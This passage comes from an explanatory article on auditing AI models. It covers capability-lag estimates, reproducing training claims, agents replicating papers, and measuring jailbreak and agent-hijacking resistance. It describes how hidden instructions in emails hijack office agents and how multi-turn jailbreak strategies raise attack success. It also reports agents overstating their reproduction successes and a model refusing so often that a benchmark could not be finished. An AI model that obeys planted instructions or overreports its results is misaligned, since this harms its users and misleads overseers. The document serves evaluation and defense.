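| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 0.75 times | 43% |

CAISI gives GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro each a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If those errors are independent, the difference between the models is 460 ± 40 points, and the odds ratio is between 11 and 18.

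The gaps in the first table are much smaller than a factor of 14 in odds, except on OTIS-AIME-2025, where GPT-5.5's perfect score makes its odds infinite. On PortBench, for instance, GPT-5.5 scores 78% and V4 Pro 44%, an odds ratio of 4.5. The factor of 14 describes single tasks and shouldn't be applied to a benchmark total, because a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose both models always solve 40 of 100 tasks and never solve another 30. On each of the remaining 30, V4 Pro succeeds half the time and GPT-5.5 succeeds 14 times out of 15, an odds ratio of 14. V4 Pro would score 55% on the whole benchmark and GPT-5.5 68%, an odds ratio of only 1.7.

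To convert points into a lag in months, CAISI plots each model's points against its release date, fits one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones, and measures the time between the lines. American models gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month. An error of 60 points in V4 Pro's estimated ability would therefore change the lag by about a month.

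### Objections to the eight-month figure

Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI that its tasks are fair and its scoring works. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description, but results for each task would help more. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such results let others check whether a benchmark measures one coherent skill or partly reflects things like formatting. Outsiders can also check CAISI's result with other tasks. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) has agents rewrite real software, including command-line tools, and runs the same tests on the old and new versions. If V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by a similar margin there, CAISI's result would be much easier to believe.

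CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. NIST, its parent institute, describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and its tasks include assessing "adversary" systems. Committing to the suite in advance and reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score both limit how far this interest could bias the results. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, which is in V4 Pro's favour. But a team can commit in advance to tests that happen to suit its own country's models, so estimates from others matter more.

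Those estimates all show a lag, though most show a shorter one than CAISI's. DeepSeek appears not to have answered CAISI publicly, but it had already said in its own report that V4 Pro's reasoning trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* finds that range broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

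Epoch AI finds that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of only four months between January and May 2026. This estimate uses a generous rule, which counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag is six months. Epoch AI adds that both figures may be too low, because open models do worse on private tests and closed labs hold back some of their best models.

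The choice of index can matter more than the choice of evaluator. For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimates a lag behind the leading models of about 1.5 months using the Artificial Analysis index, which leans towards agent and short coding tasks, and about 5 months using Epoch AI's index. Both figures measure how long ago the leaders were at Kimi K3's current level. However, scaling01 forecasts that Chinese models will need closer to nine months to reach the leaders' current level.

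The scaffold is a more serious problem for CAISI's figure. DeepSeek reports 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI measured 74% and 79%, which is nearly seven points lower for V4 Pro and about two points lower for Opus 4.6. Chance could explain part of V4 Pro's larger drop, since the standard error on its score is 2.8 points, but CAISI's set-up may also suit it less well. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps per task. Rereading a 200,000-token history at each of 500 steps would alone use 2 million weighted tokens, four times CAISI's budget, and CAISI doesn't report how often V4 Pro ran out.

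Using one scaffold for all models, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, is usually defended as fair. It does put every model under the same conditions, but it doesn't measure the best each model can do. Costa (2026) warns in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that fixed budgets can understate models' abilities or change their ranking. An auditor with enough money should run both the common scaffold and the developer's own.

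A single ability scale also hides a model's strengths because it averages results across domains. V4 Pro was ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but 17 points behind on ARC-AGI-2. The result also depends on how much weight each test gets. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine, so it may well count for as much as the three mathematics tests together. The 28-point margin probably doesn't include the effect of choosing different domains.

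CAISI's GLM-5.2 report deals with this partly by fitting a separate scale for cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on that scale and one six months older on the overall scale. The statistics also need care. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that estimators able to handle large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings when there are few models or their abilities cluster. CAISI's 35 models are few compared with the number of people who take a typical exam, but CAISI used the one-parameter version of item response theory, which is the simplest and has the fewest parameters to estimate.

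"About eight months" is thus a fair summary of the results on CAISI's suite, and four to eight months is a reasonable range for V4 Pro's general lag. The finding that V4 Pro is much closer to the leading models in mathematics than in long agent tasks is more reliable than either number, and more useful to someone deciding whether to use the model.

### Choosing between public, private and new tests

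Public tests are the right choice for checking a developer's stated score, finding faults in the set-up, and producing results that others can reproduce. They are a poor way to rank models once most models score above 90%, as on CAISI's mathematics tests.

Private tests are better for comparing models from different developers, or for deciding whether a high public score reflects a general skill. But *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted benchmarks can reach training data indirectly, for instance when one model is trained on another's output. An auditor can test an open-weight model entirely on their own server, so the questions never leave it. This isn't possible with closed models. CAISI reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the PortBench tasks, though presumably not the hidden test cases, passed through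 other companies' machines.

Newly written tests give the strongest protection against contamination, especially for open-weight models. If the auditor recorded a hash of the model's files in May, questions written in June cannot have been in its training data. But new tests are expensive to write and tend to be small. A model's score of 90% on a new 30-question exam has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, and the exam's difficulty is unknown until several other models have been tested on it. The exam also protects against contamination only for models that already exist when it is written. New tests are worth the expense when a decision depends on one surprising score, or when the audited model does much better on public tests than on private ones and other models show no such gap.

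## Testing what a developer says about training

Developers often credit a model's performance to something they did in training, such as a new layer design, cleaner data or a round of reinforcement learning. Good scores on new tasks show that the model is capable, but they don't show that the credited change is the reason. The developer may also have trained on more text than last time, for example, and the model might have done just as well without the new design. Somebody has to train a model without it to find out.

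### Three ways to test a training claim

The most direct and most expensive test is to repeat the whole training run with the same data and code. The new weights will almost certainly differ from the originals, because a different random seed or a few rounding differences can change the result, so the auditor compares the two models' scores instead. If the scores match, the published recipe is enough to produce such a model. But a full repeat can't show which part of the recipe mattered, because it repeats all of the developer's changes at once, such as a new architecture and new data.

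Repeating the training recipe with a much smaller model can cost a thousandth as much and shows whether the recipe works at that size. But an advantage at 1 billion parameters can disappear at 100 billion, and a method that seems useless in a small model may help a large one.

To find out whether one component helped, the auditor trains two models that differ only in that component and share the same size, data and number of tokens. Researchers call this a controlled comparison or an ablation. It is often the cheapest test. If the developer has published the version without the component, the auditor trains only one model. If the claim concerns a late stage of training, both versions can start from the same checkpoint.

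Only a controlled comparison can show that a particular change improved a model, and even then the result may not hold in another set-up. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Narang and colleagues that tested many proposed changes to the standard language-model design in one shared implementation and found that most didn't improve performance. A 2026 follow-up found the same in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. So a strong model's use of a new component is weak evidence that the component helps.

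### What training costs

A simple formula gives the approximate amount of computation in a training run:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each, for a total of about six. This estimate is slightly low because it leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.

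To convert operations into dollars, we assume that the auditor rents NVIDIA H100 GPUs at $2 an hour each, the rate that Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) use in *RECLAIM*, a test of AI agents. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training achieves 40% of that, each GPU performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour.

| Training run | Operations | H100-hours | Cost |
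| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.13 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 163 | $325 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 2,130 | $4,250 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10²² | 7,080 | $14,200 |
| 23 billion active parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.73 million | $3.45 million |
| 32 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million | $4.0 million |

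The last row is roughly the scale of Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 model. With 1,000 GPUs, the run would take about 83 days.

The estimate depends heavily on the 40% assumption, and two published runs suggest how far off it can be. DeepSeek reported about 2.7 million GPU-hours for the main training of DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.3 million. The gap is larger for OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model from Ai2 with 1.3 billion active parameters. Its report, as Türkoğlu quotes it, gives 5.133 trillion tokens and "256 H100 GPUs for approximately 10 days", or about 61,000 GPU-hours, while the formula gives only 28,000. If a run with 32 billion active parameters were as inefficient as OLMoE's, it would cost nearly $9 million.

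These figures also cover only the final run. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) gives the actual bills for a Turkish model with 151 million parameters. Three pretraining runs cost about $66, but the whole project, including further training, data generation and testing, cost about $286.

Testing a small gain takes several training runs per version, because scores vary with the random seed. If scores vary by half a point between seeds and the developer claims a one-point gain, the rule for choosing the number of benchmark runs gives four training runs per version. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the eight runs would cost about $34,000.

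A university could afford that, and a well-funded laboratory could afford the $4 million. Lack of data is a harder obstacle than cost to repeating a large model's training, because the developers of the strongest open-weight models don't release their training data.

### What 40 technical reports disclose

An auditor can often learn something by checking whether the developer ran the right experiment, which doesn't require training a model. Türkoğlu did this in November 2026 for 40 technical reports on open-weight models. The reports were a random sample, stratified by year, of 64 eligible reports linked in the Hugging Face transformers library, a standard collection of model code. Twenty-eight of the reports contained a total of 73 claims to a new architecture or training method, and the other 12 contained none.

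| What the study looked for | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Claims with a controlled comparison | 19 of 73 |
| Claims with a comparison that also changed other things | 20 of 73 |
| Claims with no comparison | 34 of 73 |
| Reports that state more than one training run or give a spread | 4 of 40 |
| Reports that reran the comparison models under one set-up | 8 of 40 |
| Reports that describe the data mixture fully enough to rebuild it | 2 of 40 |
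| Reports that give the number of training tokens | 29 of 40 |
| Reports that give the compute used | 12 of 40 |
| Reports that give data mixture, tokens and compute together | 1 of 40 |

OLMoE's report is the only one that discloses all three, and it also has a controlled comparison for each of its four claims. DeepSeek-V3's report has a controlled comparison for two of its three claims, and DeepSeek-V4's, by this coding, has none for its three. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onward mentions more than one training run, which is understandable at $4 million a run. But a developer can state at no cost that a result comes from one run, or that nobody tested a component separately, and Türkoğlu recommends both.

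Reports included a controlled comparison for 11 of 28 claims in 2024 and 3 of 27 in 2025. This drop doesn't show that standards slipped, because a single 2025 report, on LongCat-Flash, made nine of the 27 claims and included no controlled comparison for any of them. The number of reports with a controlled comparison for at least one claim was 5 of 10 in 2024 and 3 of 8 in 2025.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded every report separately and had to give a word-for-word quote and page number for each judgement. A script then checked that each quote appeared in the report. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements and ruled on claims that only one of the two had listed.

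The two coders often disagreed about what counted as a claim. Their lists shared 51 claims, and another 53 appeared on only one list, so the total of 73 depends heavily on Grok's decisions. They assigned the same level of evidence to 78% of the shared claims. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.67 for these judgements. Kappa was only 0.30 for whether a report fully describes its data mixture, so the count of 2 and the count of 1 that depends on it are unreliable.

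The script could also make the reports look worse than they are. When it couldn't find a quote, it lowered that judgement to the weakest level, even if the evidence was there and the model had only misquoted it. No human has checked the coding. Still, the main finding, that most claims lacked a controlled comparison, is fairly robust. There was one for 12 of the 40 claims (30%) that both coders classified identically and for 7 of the 33 (21%) that Grok settled.

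A missing comparison doesn't make a claim false, and the developer may have run the experiment without publishing it. An auditor should ask.

### Experiments on fully open models

In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) show what outsiders can test when they control the whole training process. The team trained models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters on nine public datasets, using the same tokenizer, design and training procedure. Most comparisons use 300 billion tokens per run, but the team also trained the largest model on a trillion tokens from each of the three best datasets. Since runs at a given size differ only in the data, the differences in their scores estimate its effect.

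The team released the weights, intermediate checkpoints, logs, code and scores, so anyone with a new dataset can train one model by the same procedure and compare it with the published models without paying to retrain them. At the prices above, training all four sizes on all nine datasets for 300 billion tokens each would cost about $80,000.

A badly trained baseline can make a new dataset look better than it is. Nezhurina and colleagues first compared their training procedure with Hugging Face's on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on 11 tests after 300 billion tokens, while Hugging Face's model of the same size averaged 54.1% after 350 billion. Someone who tested a new dataset with the better procedure and compared the result with Hugging Face's older model could easily and wrongly credit those 2.6 points to the data.

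The suite also shows that a small-scale test can mislead. Most datasets kept roughly the same order at every size, but MixtureVitae, which contains a lot of mathematics, code and instruction data, ranked eighth of nine at 0.13 billion parameters and fourth at 1.7 billion. An auditor who ran only the $325 experiment would have dismissed it. At the larger size, its average score nearly matches FineWeb-Edu's, but only because it does far better on two tests that favour instruction-like training data. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu leads by 64% to 59%. FineWeb-Edu may have had a slight advantage because the team had used it to tune the training procedure.

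A weak small model can also make a method seem to scale unusually well. EuroLLM-1.7B used 13 times as much compute as the FineWeb-Edu model but scored 52% against 57%. A line drawn from it to a larger EuroLLM model would be steep partly because it starts so low. The comparison isn't entirely fair to EuroLLM, which is multilingual, because the tests are mostly in English, but it is a good reason to test a scaling claim at more than two model sizes.

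The open-sci-ref models are all dense, meaning every parameter is active on every token, so the results may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models like Kimi K3.

Ai2's Olmo models are well suited to testing other parts of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, released with every checkpoint and all the training data. In March 2026, Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid (Ai2, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that replaces some attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry a running summary of the text. Ai2 says that in controlled studies it matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with 49% fewer tokens. Outsiders have the materials to test this claim, unlike Moonshot's similar claim of a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency for Kimi K3.

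With the latest release, Olmicro, such tests cost a small fraction of what repeating the full training run would. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026) counts 1,707 intermediate checkpoints across its five models. Ai2's *Olmicro* page says the release includes the full training state, which holds the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights. An auditor can therefore resume training from the middle of a run, continue to the next published checkpoint and compare the result with it. This checks whether the stated data and code produce the stated model.

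### Open-R1's partial reproduction

Most developers release much less, so outsiders have to rebuild the missing parts. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, with its weights and a report but without its training data or code. The report claimed that reinforcement learning had taught a base model to reason. It also claimed that much smaller models could learn to reason by training on R1's answers, a method known as distillation.

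Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project within days of R1's release. It planned to reproduce the distilled models first, then the reinforcement learning, then the full sequence from base model to finished R1. In May 2025 the project said the first step was complete. It had published about 350,000 worked solutions generated with R1, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them that roughly matched DeepSeek's distilled model of that size. It also released code for reinforcement learning but did not produce an open equivalent of R1.

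Open-R1 supports DeepSeek's claim about distillation. It provides little evidence about how R1 itself learned to reason, because Open-R1's training data came from the finished R1. Other groups applied reinforcement learning to small models, but many of their reported gains shrank on retesting.

Fully open base models now allow a cleaner test. According to oaoage, reinforcement learning applied directly to the 2.7-billion-parameter Olmicro raised its score on MATH500 from 37.4% to 77.3%. Since the pretraining data is public, outsiders can check whether it contains similar problems. They can also change that data and repeat the reinforcement learning to find out how much of the gain depends on the data.

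### What AI agents can reproduce

AI agents could greatly reduce the cost of this work. In an early test, OpenAI's PaperBench in 2025, agents tried to recreate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet initially scored highest, at 21%. OpenAI's o1 later reached 26% when it had 36 hours. Eight doctoral students scored 41.4% after 48 hours. These scores include partial credit on more than 8,300 small requirements, so 26% doesn't mean that o1 reproduced a quarter of the papers.

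Salunkhe and colleagues used a stricter standard in September 2026. For each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, they chose one central number in advance and asked four agents to reproduce it within a set tolerance.

| What the paper's authors released | What the agent has to do | Best agent's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code, data and weights | Run the experiment | 41% |
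| Code and data | Train the model first | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper's description | 15% |

Agents used only 18% of the GPU time available to them, and failed attempts stopped with most of their budget unspent, so a lack of computing power wasn't the problem. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent rewrote the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. The attempts cost about $12 each, or $66 for every confirmed reproduction.

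These rates probably understate what the best agents can do now. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that almost all published tests of research agents used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Special training also helps. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter agent to replicate papers, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks it had not seen in training.

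The papers in *RECLAIM* needed at most 96 H100-hours each, while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 7,000. Agents did worst on the most demanding papers, reproducing the result in 1 of 48 attempts. So agents may soon be good at running small controlled comparisons, but these results are no evidence that they can repeat a large model's training.

The agents' claims of success also have to be checked. In *RECLAIM*, agents claimed 128 successes, but the grader counted 73. One agent claimed 43 and was credited with 10, while another claimed 19 and was credited with 27. The grader, a separate language model (Claude Sonnet 5), ignored the agents' conclusions and traced each number back to the program that produced it. An agent that copied the number from the paper got zero. Human graders who scored the same runs without seeing the model's verdicts agreed with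 it fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82 (this measure penalises both false passes and false failures, and 1 is perfect).

In 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues can't say whether the agent, the random seed, the hardware or the original paper caused the discrepancy, because no human repeated those experiments on the same machines.

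A public challenge in the summer of 2026 covered far more papers with less control. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from another major conference. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 of them. It found at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

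Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required them to publish all scripts and logs and to label reduced experiments as "toy". Some of these experiments were very small. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena examined a paper about recommending AI agents by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 five mathematics problems, and the logbook labelled this as toy-scale.

The challenge uncovered real errors, including a flawed theorem and code that didn't match the paper's equations. It also produced false accusations. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) mentions one that the organisers withdrew because the agent had compared running times in different units.

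Dong and colleagues reduced such mistakes by asking authors beforehand what their code should reproduce, how closely and under what conditions. Their agent then checked 133 tables and figures in 36 papers, and human reviewers approved every complaint before it went to the authors. The agent failed to reproduce 85 of the results, but 68 of those failures required nothing from the authors. Private data or a very long experiment can prevent a rerun even when nothing is wrong with the paper. Three of the 48 successful checks still called for a correction or an explanation.

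Agents can also compare a paper with its code without rerunning the experiments, which costs much less. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an agent do this for 100 papers. It found code for 87 of them, but only 8 had code for every result it traced. It also reported 609 discrepancies. Researchers reviewed 120 of these and judged 1.7% wrong and another 8.3% trivial. The same check would work on a model release that includes training code, and an auditor could run it before paying for any GPUs.

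## Testing refusals, jailbreak resistance and agent hijacking

Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, and an auditor can test this by sending prompts and reading the answers. The resulting attack success rate depends on the auditor's choice of requests, attacks and grader as well as on the model.

These tests cover two threats. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, so the attacker is the person using the model. In agent hijacking, the attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads, such as an email, and the victim is the agent's user.

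### Choosing the requests and attacks

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, recommend defining which responses count as harmful, which requests an attacker is likely to make, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge. A precise definition isn't enough, because an auditor could define a harmful response as one containing the word "hibiscus", which is easy to check but has nothing to do with safety.

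Many hacking tasks are legitimate when a company tests its own systems and criminal otherwise. A model may therefore refuse only if the request reveals a bad purpose, so an auditor should include requests with and without a stated purpose. Including some clearly harmless requests also helps, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

A second team can easily reuse public jailbreaks, but developers can train their models to resist them. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows how much tests that rely on old attacks can understate a model's vulnerability. The strongest existing attack hijacked agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these attacks succeeded in 81%. They developed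 the attacks on one random set of office tasks and measured the success rate on others. The attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments.

An auditor who tries many attacks and reports the best one needs separate data for the same reason. Suppose 30 jailbreaks each have a true success rate of 10%, and the auditor tries them all on the same 30 requests. Each jailbreak will succeed 3 times on average, but the best one will probably succeed 6 or 7 times, so the auditor would report a rate of about 22%. Testing that jailbreak on new requests would give an unbiased estimate.

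After running the chosen attack, the auditor grades the answers and reports the number of successes and the number of attempts, because a percentage alone doesn't show how uncertain the result is. For example, zero successes in 30 independent attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%.

### How GLM-5.2 responded to hacking requests

For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote 30 single-message requests for help with offensive hacking, including planning attacks, writing exploits, carrying out sabotage and evading defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI sent the requests as written, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreak.

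GLM-5.2 behaved very differently on ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability, where it never refused. The agent gets a vulnerable version of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, and the patch that fixes the flaw, then has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it, up to a limit of 300.

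CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with hacking when the request isn't openly malicious. That is plausible, but the two tests differ in format as well as wording. The 30 requests each called for a single answer, while the ten tasks involved long sessions with tools, and a model may be less likely to refuse partway through a technical task. Adding a malicious purpose to the same ten tasks would show whether the wording or the format mattered.

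According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the safety non-profit SaferAI, and none of its biology tasks with both harmful and legitimate uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI's finding about GLM-5.2 and the first test's can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because SaferAI's tasks seem closer to CAISI's ten exploit tasks than to its 30 openly malicious requests.

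On sensitive biology questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 complied less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' external filters switched on, and GLM-5.2 without any added filters. This matches what users of each model would normally encounter, but it means the gap doesn't measure how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

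### Grading compliance and detail separately

CAISI used language models to judge whether each answer fully complied with the request, and a separate rubric for each question to measure what share of the relevant keywords the answer contained. A model can comply with a harmful request but produce an answer too vague to be useful, and a test that checks only for refusals would count that as a successful attack.

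On the hacking requests, the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, and jailbreaks often did the same in biology. One likely reason is that a jailbreak usually disguises the request, for instance by placing it in a story or an unusual format. This makes the question harder for the model to understand, and the model may devote much of its answer to the disguise. A jailbreak can therefore reduce refusals without giving the attacker more help.

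Counting keywords is only a rough measure of usefulness. The biology test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a wrong answer full of the right terms would count as detailed. An auditor needs experts to check whether detailed answers would help an attacker.

### Hijacking tests on GLM-5.2

To test agent hijacking, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a simulated office, where it used tools to handle made-up emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI hid attacks in these three kinds of data to try to make the agent carry out one of four malicious tasks, which gave 12 combinations of data type and task. For each combination, CAISI chose the one of 31 public attacks that worked best on a development set, then measured that attack's success rate on a separate test set. Partly completing the malicious task also counted as a hijacking.

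None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of scenarios tested. Zero successes in 12 independent scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 22%, while zero in 300 would lower that limit to about 1%.

CAISI also used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. After each candidate attack, it recorded the success rate of the best one found so far, and it repeated the search five times. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more candidates than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This measure is more useful than a single success rate because it shows how much effort an attack takes. However, the search covered only one malicious task and one attack route, so it is weaker evidence about hijacking in general.

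An average over several malicious tasks can hide the most serious risks. In its earlier tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI averaged the success rates for five tasks and got 57%. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another, which had a low success rate but would do far more damage, was to email the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete them and demand a ransom. A third, running a malicious script, was both harmful and often successful. The auditor should therefore report the rate for each task as well as the average.

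### Cisco's tests of longer conversations

Many attackers won't give up after one refusal. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) compared single prompts with longer conversations on eight open-weight models. The Cisco team first sent each model 1,024 prompts from a private database, with no follow-up. It then used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, as the attacker in conversations of 5 to 10 turns on average. These conversations covered 96 harmful goals and five strategies, and GPT-3.5 Turbo adapted its prompts to each reply.

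| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |
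| Average | 13.11% | 64.21% | 4.9 |

For seven of the eight models, attacks succeeded much more often in conversation than with single prompts. Testing only single prompts can therefore miss most of a model's vulnerability. It can also change the ranking, as Gemma was among the weaker models on single prompts but the most resistant in conversation.

The size of the increase is less certain, because the two tests used different requests. The team would have had to use the same harmful goals in both to isolate the effect of conversation. Chang and colleagues suggest that Gemma did well in conversation because Google emphasized safety more. But Gemma is also by far the smallest model, with one billion parameters, and may have failed to follow the conversation or been unable to do what the attacker wanted. Its above-average failure rate on single prompts is also evidence against their explanation.

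No single strategy was best against every model. One of the five, "refusal reframe", responds to a refusal by presenting the request differently. It was the least successful strategy against Mistral Large-2, Llama and Qwen, and the most successful against Phi-4, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma. An auditor who tried only one strategy could easily rank some models wrongly.

The study's sample size is also unclear. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations "across all models", but no division of 499 conversations among eight models could produce these percentages. Llama's 87.02% requires at least 131 conversations (114 successes), and the eight rates together require at least 833. The team may have meant about 499 per model, since 96 goals and five strategies make 480 combinations. A rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 480 conversations, but over 6 with 62, an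 eighth of 499.

Results for individual techniques are even less reliable. Only 21 of the 1,024 single prompts used methods the team calls "Complex Jailbreak", so a rate of 50% on those would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Cisco sells security testing for AI models and says the report is meant partly to show the value of such products, which is a reason for another team to repeat the tests. That would be difficult because the prompts are private.

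### How repeated attempts raise the rate

If an attack has probability p of succeeding each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an attack has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. An average success rate of 10% across many requests doesn't imply this, because the attack could work every time on one request in ten and never on the others, in which case repeating it on the same request would make no difference.

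| Attempts per request | Attack has a 10% chance on every request | Attack always works on 1 request in 10 and never on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 25 | 93% | 10% |

Real attacks fall somewhere in between. When CAISI tried each of its five hijacking tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With a 57% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of the 25 attempts would almost certainly have worked in each, so the attack must have failed nearly every time in some scenarios.

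Sampling settings also affect how much repeating a request helps. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests at various temperatures. The average success rate for one attempt barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual requests became much more varied. Two audits at different temperatures could therefore report the same success rate for one attempt but very different rates for the best of 25 attempts.

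An auditor should report the attack success rates for both one attempt and many attempts where possible. The rate for one attempt is a reasonable guide when each attempt is costly or likely to get the attacker caught. People who run an open-weight model on their own computer can try as often as they like, so the rate for many attempts is closer to what they could achieve.

### Errors by the grader

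Most large audits use a language model to grade the answers, and it makes mistakes in both directions. The measured rate is

measured rate = true rate × share of real successes caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of the successes but wrongly counts 5% of the failures as successes. The measured success rate would be 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the reported successes would be false. Such errors matter most for the safest models, because few attacks on them succeed and the grader has many failures to misjudge.

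Chang and colleagues warn that their results may include both false positives and false negatives. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model in 2025, both conducted the attacks and graded the conversations. For gpt-oss-20b, they measured a 6.35% attack success rate on single prompts and considered this roughly consistent with OpenAI's own jailbreak tests. But the model refused 96.0% to 98.2% of the time in those tests, which implies a failure rate of only 1.8% to 4.0%. Harder prompts could explain the difference, as could a grader that caught every successful attack but also wrongly flagged between 2.4% and 4.6% of safe answers.

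False alarms add up when the auditor counts the best of many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, and its errors are independent, a model that never gives harmful help will still appear to fail on about 40% of requests after 25 attempts each. Chouldechova and colleagues compare two ways of counting. In one, a separate scorer picks the most promising answer and the grader judges only that one. In the other, the grader judges every answer, so a single false alarm counts the request as a failure. On the same answers, the second method can never give a lower failure rate than the first.

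The best check is to have people grade a random sample of the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample should include answers that the grader marked as refusals, because checking only the reported successes would reveal false alarms but not missed attacks. With both error rates, the auditor can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

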